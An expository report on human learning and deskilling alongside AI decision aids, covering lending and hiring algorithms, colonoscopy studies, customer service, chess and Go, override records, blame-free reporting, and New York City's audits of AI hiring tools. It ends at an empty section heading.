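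The figures in this example of such a bonus are invented. Among 400 past interviewees with a familiar background, 30% received an offer. Among 16 with an unusual background, 25% did. An algorithm without the bonus would choose people with the familiar background. An algorithm with the bonus adds to each rate its standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The scores become 32% and 36%, so it chooses people with the unusual background. If it interviews another 84 of them and their success rate stays at 25%, their score falls to 29% and it goes back to choosing people with the familiar background. If their success rate turns out to be 35%, the company has found good candidates whom it would otherwise have missed.

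Li, Raymond and Bergman found that their algorithm selected a more diverse group of applicants than the company's recruiters had, and that these applicants were more likely to be hired. Ordinary algorithms also improved on the recruiters' hiring rate, but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The researchers applied the algorithms to old applications and did not use them to hire people, so they had to estimate how applicants whom the company never interviewed would have done, which is the selective labels problem again. An offer also reflects the company's opinion of a candidate and does not show how well the person would have done the job.

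Exploration costs more in lending than in interviewing. On the earlier figures, a repaid loan earns 1,000 euros and a default costs 9,000. Forty random loans to the group whose default risk the AI estimates at 40% would lose about 120,000 euros if that estimate were right, and 40,000 if the true risk were 20%. Even at 20%, the lender would refuse these applicants, because its cut-off is 10%. Learning that the model had badly overestimated their risk might be worth the money if the group shared an ethnic origin or if the lender planned to offer smaller loans, but not otherwise.

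Testing applicants just above the cut-off is more useful. In the earlier example, the AI puts a group's risk at 12% when the true risk is 7%. The lender would need to make about 280 loans to this group before a rough 95% interval around 7% fell below 10%. If the AI's estimate were right, those loans would lose 56,000 euros on average. If the true risk were 7%, they would earn 84,000 euros, and the lender could keep lending to similar people. But the results might take years, and by then the economy or the model might have changed. The experiment would also harm borrowers who default, leaving them with debts and damaged credit records.

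### What drives the results

Each model depends heavily on one or two assumptions, and few of them have much contact with real organisations.

| Model | Assumption that matters most | Contact with real organisations or people |
|---|---|---|
| March | The code learns only from people who really do know more than it does | None in the original paper |
| Sturm and colleagues, 2021 | Machines can add useful knowledge that people lack | None in the simulations, but a separate case study of one trading firm |
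| Hendriks and colleagues, 2023 | An organisation can control how far people and AI influence each other | None in the simulations, but a separate experiment with teams |
| Sen and Jakkaraju | Later decisions tend to repeat the pattern of earlier ones | An experiment on company takeovers |
| Li, Raymond and Bergman | Researchers can estimate how applicants without interviews would have done | Past applications to one company |

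March's assumption is especially doubtful for lending. In his model, the better-informed people influence the code because reality is specified in the simulation, so they can be identified. A lender has to work out who they are from repayments. If an officer is right about seasonal workers but the lender refuses them all, there will be no repayments to show it. Slow conformity would preserve the officer's belief, but the lender would still have no evidence for changing the manual. It needs to make some loans to seasonal workers as well as keep some officers who disagree with the manual.

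Sen and Jakkaraju's experiment tested predictions of how share prices respond when a company announces a takeover. An expert who chose the variables and then let the machine refine the formula did better than a machine that searched first. The machine's formula fitted past deals but did not work for newer ones. This supports their view that an expert who knows the field well should go first, though the experiment tests the order of work more than the memory rules that produce the result in the simulation.

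Basing a model's numbers on people's behaviour can also make it more realistic. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) used a simulation to plan an experiment on how strategies pass from one generation of learners to the next, and set the simulation's rates of discovery and learning from pilot data. The simulation also treats the difficulty of discovering a better strategy separately from the difficulty of learning it. Many organisational models would benefit from the same distinction, because a lender gains little from a pattern its AI has found if no officer can understand or apply it.

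Changing beliefs slowly helps in more than one model. *Cautious Exploitation* found that slow updating worked well in many settings when combined with a strategy that mostly chose whatever already looked best. This suggests that a lender might not need much deliberate experimentation if it also avoided drawing firm conclusions from a few results. But slow updating cannot help a lender that approves no one from a group, because it gets no results from that group to update on.

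These models do not give managers a numerical target. Cattani and Kim (2021) observe in *Variety-seeking, learning and performance* that computational models support the idea that variety improves learning but do not offer precise guidelines. March's learning rates have no obvious equivalent in personnel records, so a lender cannot use those records to determine how many of its officers should disagree with the score. It can calculate how many random loans it would need to detect an error of a given size, because that requires ordinary statistics rather than a theory of how organisations learn.

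## Skill and performance over months and years

In a simulation of organisational learning, the researcher decides how fast people learn, so the simulation cannot show how a year of using a risk score affects a real loan officer's judgement. Measuring that effect requires testing the officer without the score, both before the lender introduces it and a year later. Everyday results cannot replace these tests, because an officer with poor judgement can get good results by following a good system. Most of the relevant measurements come from fields other than lending and cover periods from half an hour to several years.

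### Losing the aid without warning

*The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 291 people were given twelve investment puzzles of five rounds each. In each round, participants used the opinions of four experts, whose reliability followed a hidden pattern, to judge whether a simulated market was in a high or a low state. They learned the right answer after every round and knew that finding the pattern would earn them more money. During the first six puzzles, 149 of them also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The predictions then stopped without warning.

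| Share of correct decisions | First six puzzles | Last six puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Had the model's predictions at first | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had them | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Most of the first group's drop of almost 10 percentage points in accuracy came from losing the model's good advice. The 3.2-point gap between the groups in the second half is a better measure of what the model's users had failed to learn. Nobody lost an existing skill, because the task was new to everyone. The gap is less certain than the researchers' test makes it appear, because the test seems to treat every decision as independent, although each person made 30 in the second half.

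After losing access to the model, its former users trailed the other group by 5 or 6 points in the first two puzzles and by 1 point in the last. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the former users caught up, although the study found no significant improvement in either group during the second half.

They also looked at the effect of blind trust. For 12.1% of the model's users, about 18 people, the first prediction was wrong. They overrode 25.9% of later predictions, compared with 20.4% for the others, although the model was equally accurate for both groups. Once the model was removed, they made 65.4% of their decisions correctly, compared with 61.4% for the others, and did about as well as people who had never had it. The comparison is fair because chance decided who saw the early mistake, but the group was very small and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.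 A lender could try starting an officer's training with a file that the system gets wrong.

On these figures, losing access to the system occasionally, such as when a lender's system fails one day a month, is in itself a minor problem. The model raised people's performance by 11.5 points while they had it and lowered it by 3.2 points afterwards, so they would have to work without it for more than three and a half times as long as they had worked with it before the loss outweighed the gain.

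Officers need their own skill more when the system is running but wrong. In the experiment, people did not get better at recognising the model's mistakes with practice. If anything, they overrode fewer of its wrong predictions over time. This weakness would matter in a recession, when old repayment data no longer describe current borrowers. As Bauer and colleagues point out, people then have to make the decisions until there is enough new data to retrain the model.

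In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Spatola reports that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. This reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the AI later gave wrong guidance. The article gives no sample or effect size, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not whether it is large enough to matter to an employer.

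### Three months of colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss among professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. One measure of the doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations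 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The before-and-after design allows other explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. That freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI). The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. They also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking.

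The drop varied greatly between the centres:

| Centre | Before AI | Without AI, after its introduction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large drops at centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the drops were so uneven. It explains the overall fall less convincingly, because regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at low-scoring centres, and those fell too.

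The results of examinations with AI are stronger evidence of a change in the patients. A randomised trial had found that this system raised detection by about a fifth. If the endoscopists and patients had stayed the same, endoscopists using AI should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients, but they found them in only 25.3%. Detection was therefore lower than expected both with and without AI. Either a group of patients with fewer adenomas or endoscopists who had begun to search less carefully, with or without AI, would produce this pattern, and the study cannot distinguish between the two. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

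In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists may have reallocated their skills. With the AI detecting growths, they might focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding how to treat what they find. This division of labour could be sensible, provided the hospital keeps enough unaided skill for when the AI is unavailable or misleading. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Three of the Polish researchers reply in the same correspondence that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

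### Longer studies in Norway and Japan

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) observed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that includes growths other than adenomas. Mori also took part in the Polish study.

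| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. The rise that remained after its removal mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations, because three doctors with lower detection rates each did 25 or fewer at that stage. The remaining rise almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The experienced group showed no significant change at any stage.

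These results make a large lasting loss unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one. For the experienced endoscopists, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial also cannot identify which doctors lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues count six who got worse and five who got better, but with about 100 examinations per stage, an individual's rate can easily change by 10 percentage points by chance.

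Less experienced doctors would normally improve with practice. Their examinations in the last stage took place, on average, about 17 months after those in the first, so an unchanged score could mean that they missed improvement they would have made without AI. The trial could not test this because it had no comparison group that trained without AI.

The Polish and Norwegian findings can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who expects the AI to mark every growth may search less actively on days when it is off, but recover the habit once the AI is permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. Recovery that depends on giving up the AI would do little for a loan officer who uses the system every day.

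However, a three-year study in which doctors also alternated between working with and without AI found no such decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues installed AI in half of the examination rooms at one Japanese centre and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with AI to patients examined without it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better even in the rooms without AI, while those with lower initial detection rates neither improved nor declined there.

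The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the Japanese study the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill endoscopists. It contrasts this result with a decline in a Polish study, which it attributes especially to less experienced doctors, although all the doctors in that study were highly experienced. It also notes that the Japanese team included developers of the AI system.

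The detection rate may be a poor measure of what matters. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. It argues that a difference between the patients is a more likely explanation, since the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across and would be hard to overlook. The numbers are too small to show which explanation is right. But if AI does distract doctors, a hospital that judged them only by how often they found an adenoma would not notice.

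Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and concluded that the evidence of harm from reliance does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The same is true of the evidence on colonoscopy.

### People who learned from AI

After working with AI, some people perform better without it than they did before. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a tool that suggested replies to customer-service agents during chats. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that the study covered 5,179 agents and that the tool helped newer and less skilled agents most but did not significantly help the most skilled or experienced.

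Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that during occasional outages, agents who had used the tool still handled chats faster than they had before its introduction, which suggests they had learned from it. The improvement was greater for those who had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely. The outages were temporary, so they do not show how much the agents would have retained if the company had withdrawn the tool permanently.

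In Bauer's experiment, people who followed the AI closely learned less, whereas here they learned more. This is probably because Bauer's AI gave people a prediction, such as that the market is high, without a method for working it out. A suggested reply contains the solution to the customer's problem and a way of explaining it, so an agent who sends it also sees how to handle similar chats. By the same reasoning, an officer would learn little from a score of 12%, but could learn something from a note such as "compare the debt in the bureau's record with the receipt dated March".

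Better performance while using an AI tool does not prove that people have learned. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform with an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Customer ratings rose most for the human agents whose ratings had been lowest, but fell for those whose ratings had been highest. The paper leaves long-run learning and deskilling to future research. The low-rated agents may have learned from the assistant or just passed on its answers.

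Chess provides a much longer record. Cheap chess computers appeared in the West in the late 1970s but not in the Soviet Union, which was short of microchips, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Mastering the Game*. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to estimate how the computers affected players, with data on more than 20,000 people and 500,000 tournament games. Access to a computer improved people's play because it gave them an opponent when human training partners were scarce.

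Players who trained against computers did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers did not make them. Loan officers trained only on cases generated by their lender's own model could have the same problem. They might become good at weighing income against debt but never encounter a forged pay slip.

Professional players of the board game Go improved after a program stronger than any human became available. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared 749,190 of their moves with the program's solutions. The improvement was greatest early in the game, when uncertainty is highest. Because the moves were judged against the program's, a player could score well by memorising its openings without understanding them. But the players chose their own moves in real games, so whatever they had learned was available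 to them without the program.

Human traders and an AI system at Allianz Global Investors appear to have learned from each other. *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Koppe and colleagues, 2021) analysed digital records from the company, where the system learned by trial and error and made real trades. It found that learning in both directions could improve trading performance, apparently because each side's progress helped the other. In a later thesis, Sturm reports that the traders and the system could together outperform either alone, a synergy that depended on the company coordinating their roles and the transfer of knowledge between them.

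A trading desk suits this unusually well because traders soon find out whether a trade made money, whereas lenders get slow and incomplete feedback on outcomes. The case is also exploratory and covers a single company.

### How lost skill spreads through an organisation

A lender can cope with one officer's loss of skill if colleagues notice and can help. The danger is greater if all the officers lose the same skill at once, or if nobody trains their replacements.

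The first case involved accountants whose software calculated the value of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The software was of an older kind, built from rules that people had written. According to Bauer and colleagues' summary of a 2018 case study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and others, the accountants' loss of skill stayed hidden until they lost access to the software.

In a 2023 paper on an accounting firm, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained how such a loss can build up over several years. As staff rely more on automation, they become complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, check its results less carefully and do less to maintain their skills. Their skills decline, which makes them rely on the software even more. Managers become complacent too, so both they and their staff may fail to notice the decline.

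Suppose a lender's officers stop reading pay slips because the system extracts the income automatically. After a few years, the lender might drop pay slips from its training course. At that point both the officers and the organisation have lost the skill, and hiring one careful officer will not restore it to the organisation. This is still organisational learning in the sense of a lasting change in routines, even though the lender may need the skill it has lost.

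Matthew Beane's 2019 study of surgical trainees shows how an organisation can fail to train its next experts. Beane spent two years observing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites and interviewed surgeons at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees learn by helping. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can do almost everything alone from a console, so trainees spent much more of their time watching.

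Only a minority became competent, and they did so by getting around the usual rules of training. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and sought out operations where they could struggle with little supervision. Beane warned of surgeons trained too narrowly and too few experts to meet demand. The surgeon controls these robots directly, so the study is not about AI advice. But the problem could easily arise where an AI system takes over the simple cases that beginners used to practise on. If the lender's system decides the easy applications, a new officer has to start with the hard ones.

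Experienced surgeons can work well under such an arrangement for years, so the hospital's results would not show the problem until those surgeons retired. Even a careful comparison of the same surgeons before and after the change would therefore miss it.

### What predicts gain or loss

| Setting | What the system gave people | Time span | Performance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment puzzles | An answer | About half an hour | Worse than people who never had it |
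| Colonoscopy, Poland | Marks on the screen | About six months | Fewer adenomas found, for disputed reasons |
| Colonoscopy, Norway | Marks on the screen | Over three years, in stages | No clear change |
| Colonoscopy, Japan | Marks on the screen | Three years | Better for strong detectors, unchanged for others |
| Customer service | Suggested replies | Months | Faster than before |
| Chess | An opponent | Years | Better, except at exploiting human mistakes |

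Feedback alone does not prevent a loss of learning. Bauer's participants saw the right answer after every round, but those with the model still learned less. This qualifies the re-analysis in which feedback seemed to make explanations more useful, although Bauer's model gave no explanations. Feedback may help only if people have first tried to work out the answer themselves.

AI can also give doctors feedback they did not get before. An endoscopist who overlooks a growth usually never finds out, but AI can reveal the mistake immediately by marking the growth on the screen. This may be how the better Japanese doctors improved, though the study did not test that explanation.

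Occasional practice without the aid also does not clearly predict whether people gain or lose skill. Doctors in both Poland and Japan regularly worked without AI, yet detection fell in the Polish study and held up in the Japanese one. Experience does not clearly predict the result either. In customer service, AI helped beginners most, but beginners in Bauer's study learned less with the model, and in the Japanese study, doctors who were already good made lasting gains.

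The most consistent difference between the studies is whether people still have to do the task themselves. A chess player has to find a move against the computer, and a Go player has to choose a move in a tournament. The people in Bauer's experiment could accept an answer and move on, and Spatola found the same problem with direct answers. The studies also differ in many other ways, and the agents who learned from suggested replies are a partial exception, since they could send the replies unchanged.

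This is a reason for the lender to ask officers to judge some files before they see the score. It could also use practice files with known errors to measure their unaided skill each year. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% correct, it would need about 1,100 judgements in each year, or 55 from each of 20 officers. The lender as a whole could manage that total, but 55 judgements are too few to assess any one officer.

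Such a test would still measure only individual skill. To find out what the organisation had learned, the lender would have to check whether its manuals, training and lending rules had improved, and whether the improvement lasted when staff left or the provider replaced the model. The customer-service tool is a harder case because it learned from past chats, including those of the best agents. It can preserve their knowledge after they leave, but the company may lose that knowledge if it changes supplier.

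Hardly any studies have measured learning across whole organisations. The trading case recorded a group's performance, and the accounting case traced a loss of skill through a firm, but neither compared similar organisations with and without the system. The few studies that last longer than a year or two mostly follow doctors and board game players, so they cannot show whether a lender that has used a risk score for ten years understands its borrowers better than it did at first.

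## Decision records, audits and incident reviews

A yearly test may show that the judgement of the lender's officers is getting worse, but not why one of them refused the applicant with the settled debt. Somebody has to reconstruct that decision, and how well they can do so depends on what the lender recorded at the time. The lender could also use these records to learn where its officers and its model go wrong. But people tend to write down less when they expect punishment, so using the records to hold them accountable can make it harder to learn from mistakes.

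### What to record about a loan

The logs that EU law will require might contain little more than the score and the time. A more useful record would have six fields, filled in here with invented entries for the refused applicant.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's judgement before seeing the score | 7% risk, approve | Did the officer have a view, and did the score change it? |
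| Recommendation and model version | 12%, refuse, version 4.2 | Which model produced this, and can an investigator run it again? |
| Explanation shown | "Debt added four points" | Could the officer have spotted the error from the screen? |
| Final decision | Refuse | What did the officer sign, and how often do officers end up agreeing with the system? |
| Reason for any override | None required | What did the officer know that the model did not? |
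| Later outcome | No loan, debt found to be settled | Was the decision right? |

The version number is of little use unless the lender also keeps the data the model received, because the bureau may since have corrected the entry. The fifth field shows a flaw in the lender's rules, which require a reason only for overrides. This officer abandoned their own judgement without having to say why. It would be better to ask for a reason whenever the final decision differs from either the officer's own judgement or the model's recommendation.

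Without the first field, the record would show only agreement. Suppose two officers each agree with the system in the end on 950 of 1,000 files. The first had reached the same answer independently on 930 of them and changed their mind on 20, while the second had reached it on 700 and changed their mind on 250. Their agreement rates are identical, but the score has far more influence on the second officer's decisions.

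Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk of repeat violence in domestic abuse cases. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time, according to *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article in the trade publication People Managing People. That could mean that the system is good, or that officers have stopped judging cases for themselves. A sample of judgements made before officers saw the score would help to distinguish the two.

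Recording a careful first judgement takes a lot of time. An officer who normally gets through 210 files a day would get through only 160 if they spent an extra ten minutes reading the documents for each of ten files. Making a one-minute guess on each of those ten instead would reduce the total by only five, but would record little more than a first impression.

Asking officers for a first judgement on every file could also make decisions less accurate if the model is better than they are. Berger and colleagues found that people who have committed to an answer often keep it when the AI is right and they are wrong. The lender could limit both problems by asking for first judgements on only a small random sample of files. The legal risk is harder to avoid. An applicant who sues could use a note that the officer would have approved the loan as strong evidence, so a cautious lender may prefer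 not to record it.

### Overrides as data

Many organisations record less than this. Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect quoted by People Managing People, says that when someone overrides an AI system, the organisation usually records the final outcome but often not the disagreement. It then can't tell whether its staff are correcting the model's mistakes or rejecting good recommendations.

Counting overrides is useful, but the count alone doesn't explain them. LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025) points out that a rising override rate may mean that the model is deteriorating or that staff do not trust it. The other fields in the record can help distinguish the two. If overrides jump in the week the provider installs version 4.3, the model is the likely cause. If they jump at only one branch, the lender should probably talk to the staff there.

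An override rate near zero can have a cause unrelated to the model. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Advisers could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* attributes the advisers' difficulties to heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they attracted attention from superiors. An adviser who disagreed with a category but had orders not to change it would not be showing *automation bias*. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that earlier research concentrated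 on the limits of caseworkers' thinking and neglected conditions like these.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives advice based on such lessons in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It recommends that institutions record and analyse every override, measure how quickly staff react, audit a sample of decision logs (10%, for example) and periodically test staff without the system. It also suggests planting anomalies to see whether staff notice them. These are sensible ways to find problems, but the checklist is a self-assessment tool and offers no evidence that following it improves decisions. It also doesn't supply the missing outcomes of refused applicants, though the lender can still have a second person check the facts in a sample of refusals, which would be enough to discover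 a settled debt.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Some mistakes leave no trace in a decision record. Suppose a loan officer refuses an application on Monday, then realises on Friday that a receipt they ignored proved that a debt was settled. If nobody else knows and reporting the mistake would lead to a warning, the officer has an obvious reason to keep quiet. The lender then loses the chance to correct the refusal and whatever caused it.

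Amy Edmondson found signs of this in a 1996 study of eight hospital units. She had expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. Interviews suggested that nurses in those units were more willing to admit mistakes, whereas nurses elsewhere feared the consequences. Eight units is a small sample, but the study is a good reason not to rank branches by how many errors they report.

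Aviation has the longest experience with protected reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

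The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details from the reports and sends out alerts about hazards. The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still make a formal finding. However, it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years.

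The best evidence that protecting staff increases reporting comes from Denmark, which in 2001 made reports by aviation staff confidential and largely exempt from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, presumably because controllers became more willing to report. Showing that the extra reports prevented accidents is much harder, since aircraft, training and navigation improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is.

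Such a scheme would probably achieve less in lending. An officer who wrongly refuses a loan usually never finds out and loses nothing, whereas a pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows it and would have died with the passengers. Protection can encourage people to report the mistakes they notice, but the lender would still have to look for the others. Anonymity is also harder to preserve, because the details of a case may identify the officer at a small branch.

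Under a *just culture*, as EU aviation law defines it, an organisation does not punish staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. To tell these apart, the psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether similarly qualified colleagues would have done the same in the same circumstances. An officer who had two minutes per file and did not open the receipts would pass this test, since nobody could open them all in that time. An officer who invented a reason for a refusal should fail it. But if every officer at the branch invented reasons, they would all pass, so someone from outside the branch needs to apply the test.

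### What the injured person is owed

The refused applicant may be infuriated to lose a loan, and perhaps a home, while the lender proposes to learn from the case and promises its staff that nobody will be punished. A confidential report gives the applicant no explanation and no prospect of consequences, so it is not accountability in Bovens's sense.

One answer is to separate reporting for learning from reporting that can lead to sanctions, and to protect only what people volunteer. American health care has a version of this. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 largely prevents lawyers from obtaining the analyses of mistakes that hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record, even if the hospital puts a copy in the safety file.

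The lender's decision record would correspond to the medical record. The applicant, the ombudsman or a court could use it to establish what happened, and a named manager would have to answer for the result. The officer's confidential account of why they skipped the receipts would go to a separate team with no say over pay or discipline. That team could tell the manager that the two-minute limit was causing errors without revealing who said so.

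This arrangement fails the applicant when an important fact exists only in the confidential report. If the officer admits to ignoring a receipt, the lender should not need to disclose the admission, but it should have to reopen the file, correct the refusal and tell the applicant that it made a mistake. Otherwise, the applicant would bear the loss in order to protect the officer. Agyei proposes a similar framework for clinical AI that combines incident investigation with ways of informing patients and giving them redress.

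Protected reports are also useless if nobody acts on them, as happened with Taylor's warnings about the Australian benefit system and Palmen's about the Dutch one. NASA can issue an alert but cannot order an airline or the FAA to change anything. The EDPS checklist goes a little further by recommending that staff be able to halt a system they suspect has a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. A lender could at least require a senior manager to reply to each serious report in writing by a fixed date.

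### New York City's audits of hiring tools

An audit can find patterns that neither staff nor applicants would notice. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

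For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the bias audits and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. These figures do not prove that the others broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether their use qualifies. An employer with no audit on its website might have no such tool, might consider its tool outside the law, or might have audited the tool without publishing the results. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether the employer is complying.

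A good override log could settle part of that question. If recruiters almost never advance a candidate whom the tool ranks low, an employer can hardly argue that the ranking is a minor factor. The law does not require such a log, though, and an employer that kept one might be collecting evidence against itself. Employers have the same incentive not to publish audits. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for failing to comply at $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that publishes a bad ratio may therefore take a greater risk than one that publishes nothing. A safe harbour, which would shield employers from liability for what they disclose, might encourage more to publish, but rejected applicants would lose a claim, which is also the objection to protected reporting by staff.

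The audits that do appear are hard to interpret. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two years.

Many applicants had also not stated their sex or race, and these gaps can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 200 applicants left the question blank. If they were 100 men, of whom 50 advanced, and 100 women, of whom 30 advanced, the true ratio would be 0.79, just below the usual threshold. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often change whether the ratio met the threshold.

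Pooling results from different jobs can also hide disparities between groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a study of 4 million applications that one supplier's tools had assessed for 150 employers. The pooled results met the four-fifths standard. When the researchers looked at each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a job where the tool's recommendations failed that standard for their group. For example, a tool might recommend 80 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but only 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. It would recommend half of each group overall, but in finance a Black applicant would be half as likely to be recommended as a white applicant.

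Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has been weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement for July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

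All 32 companies had published audits, so the review could reveal nothing about the far larger number that had published none. The department had said that it received few complaints, but that is poor evidence of compliance when applicants do not know that a tool rejected them and the hotline sends them elsewhere. Its commissioner at the time admitted in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department had no expertise in AI and had received no new resources for the job.

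The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in the comptroller's audit in full, including better handling of complaints, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations proactively. It has since gained a new commissioner and a larger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a much more aggressive agency with algorithmic decisions among its priorities. However, agencies can take a long time to do what they have promised an auditor. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the comptroller found the city had only partly implemented recommendations from 2023 on its own use of AI.

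### Auditors inside and outside the organisation

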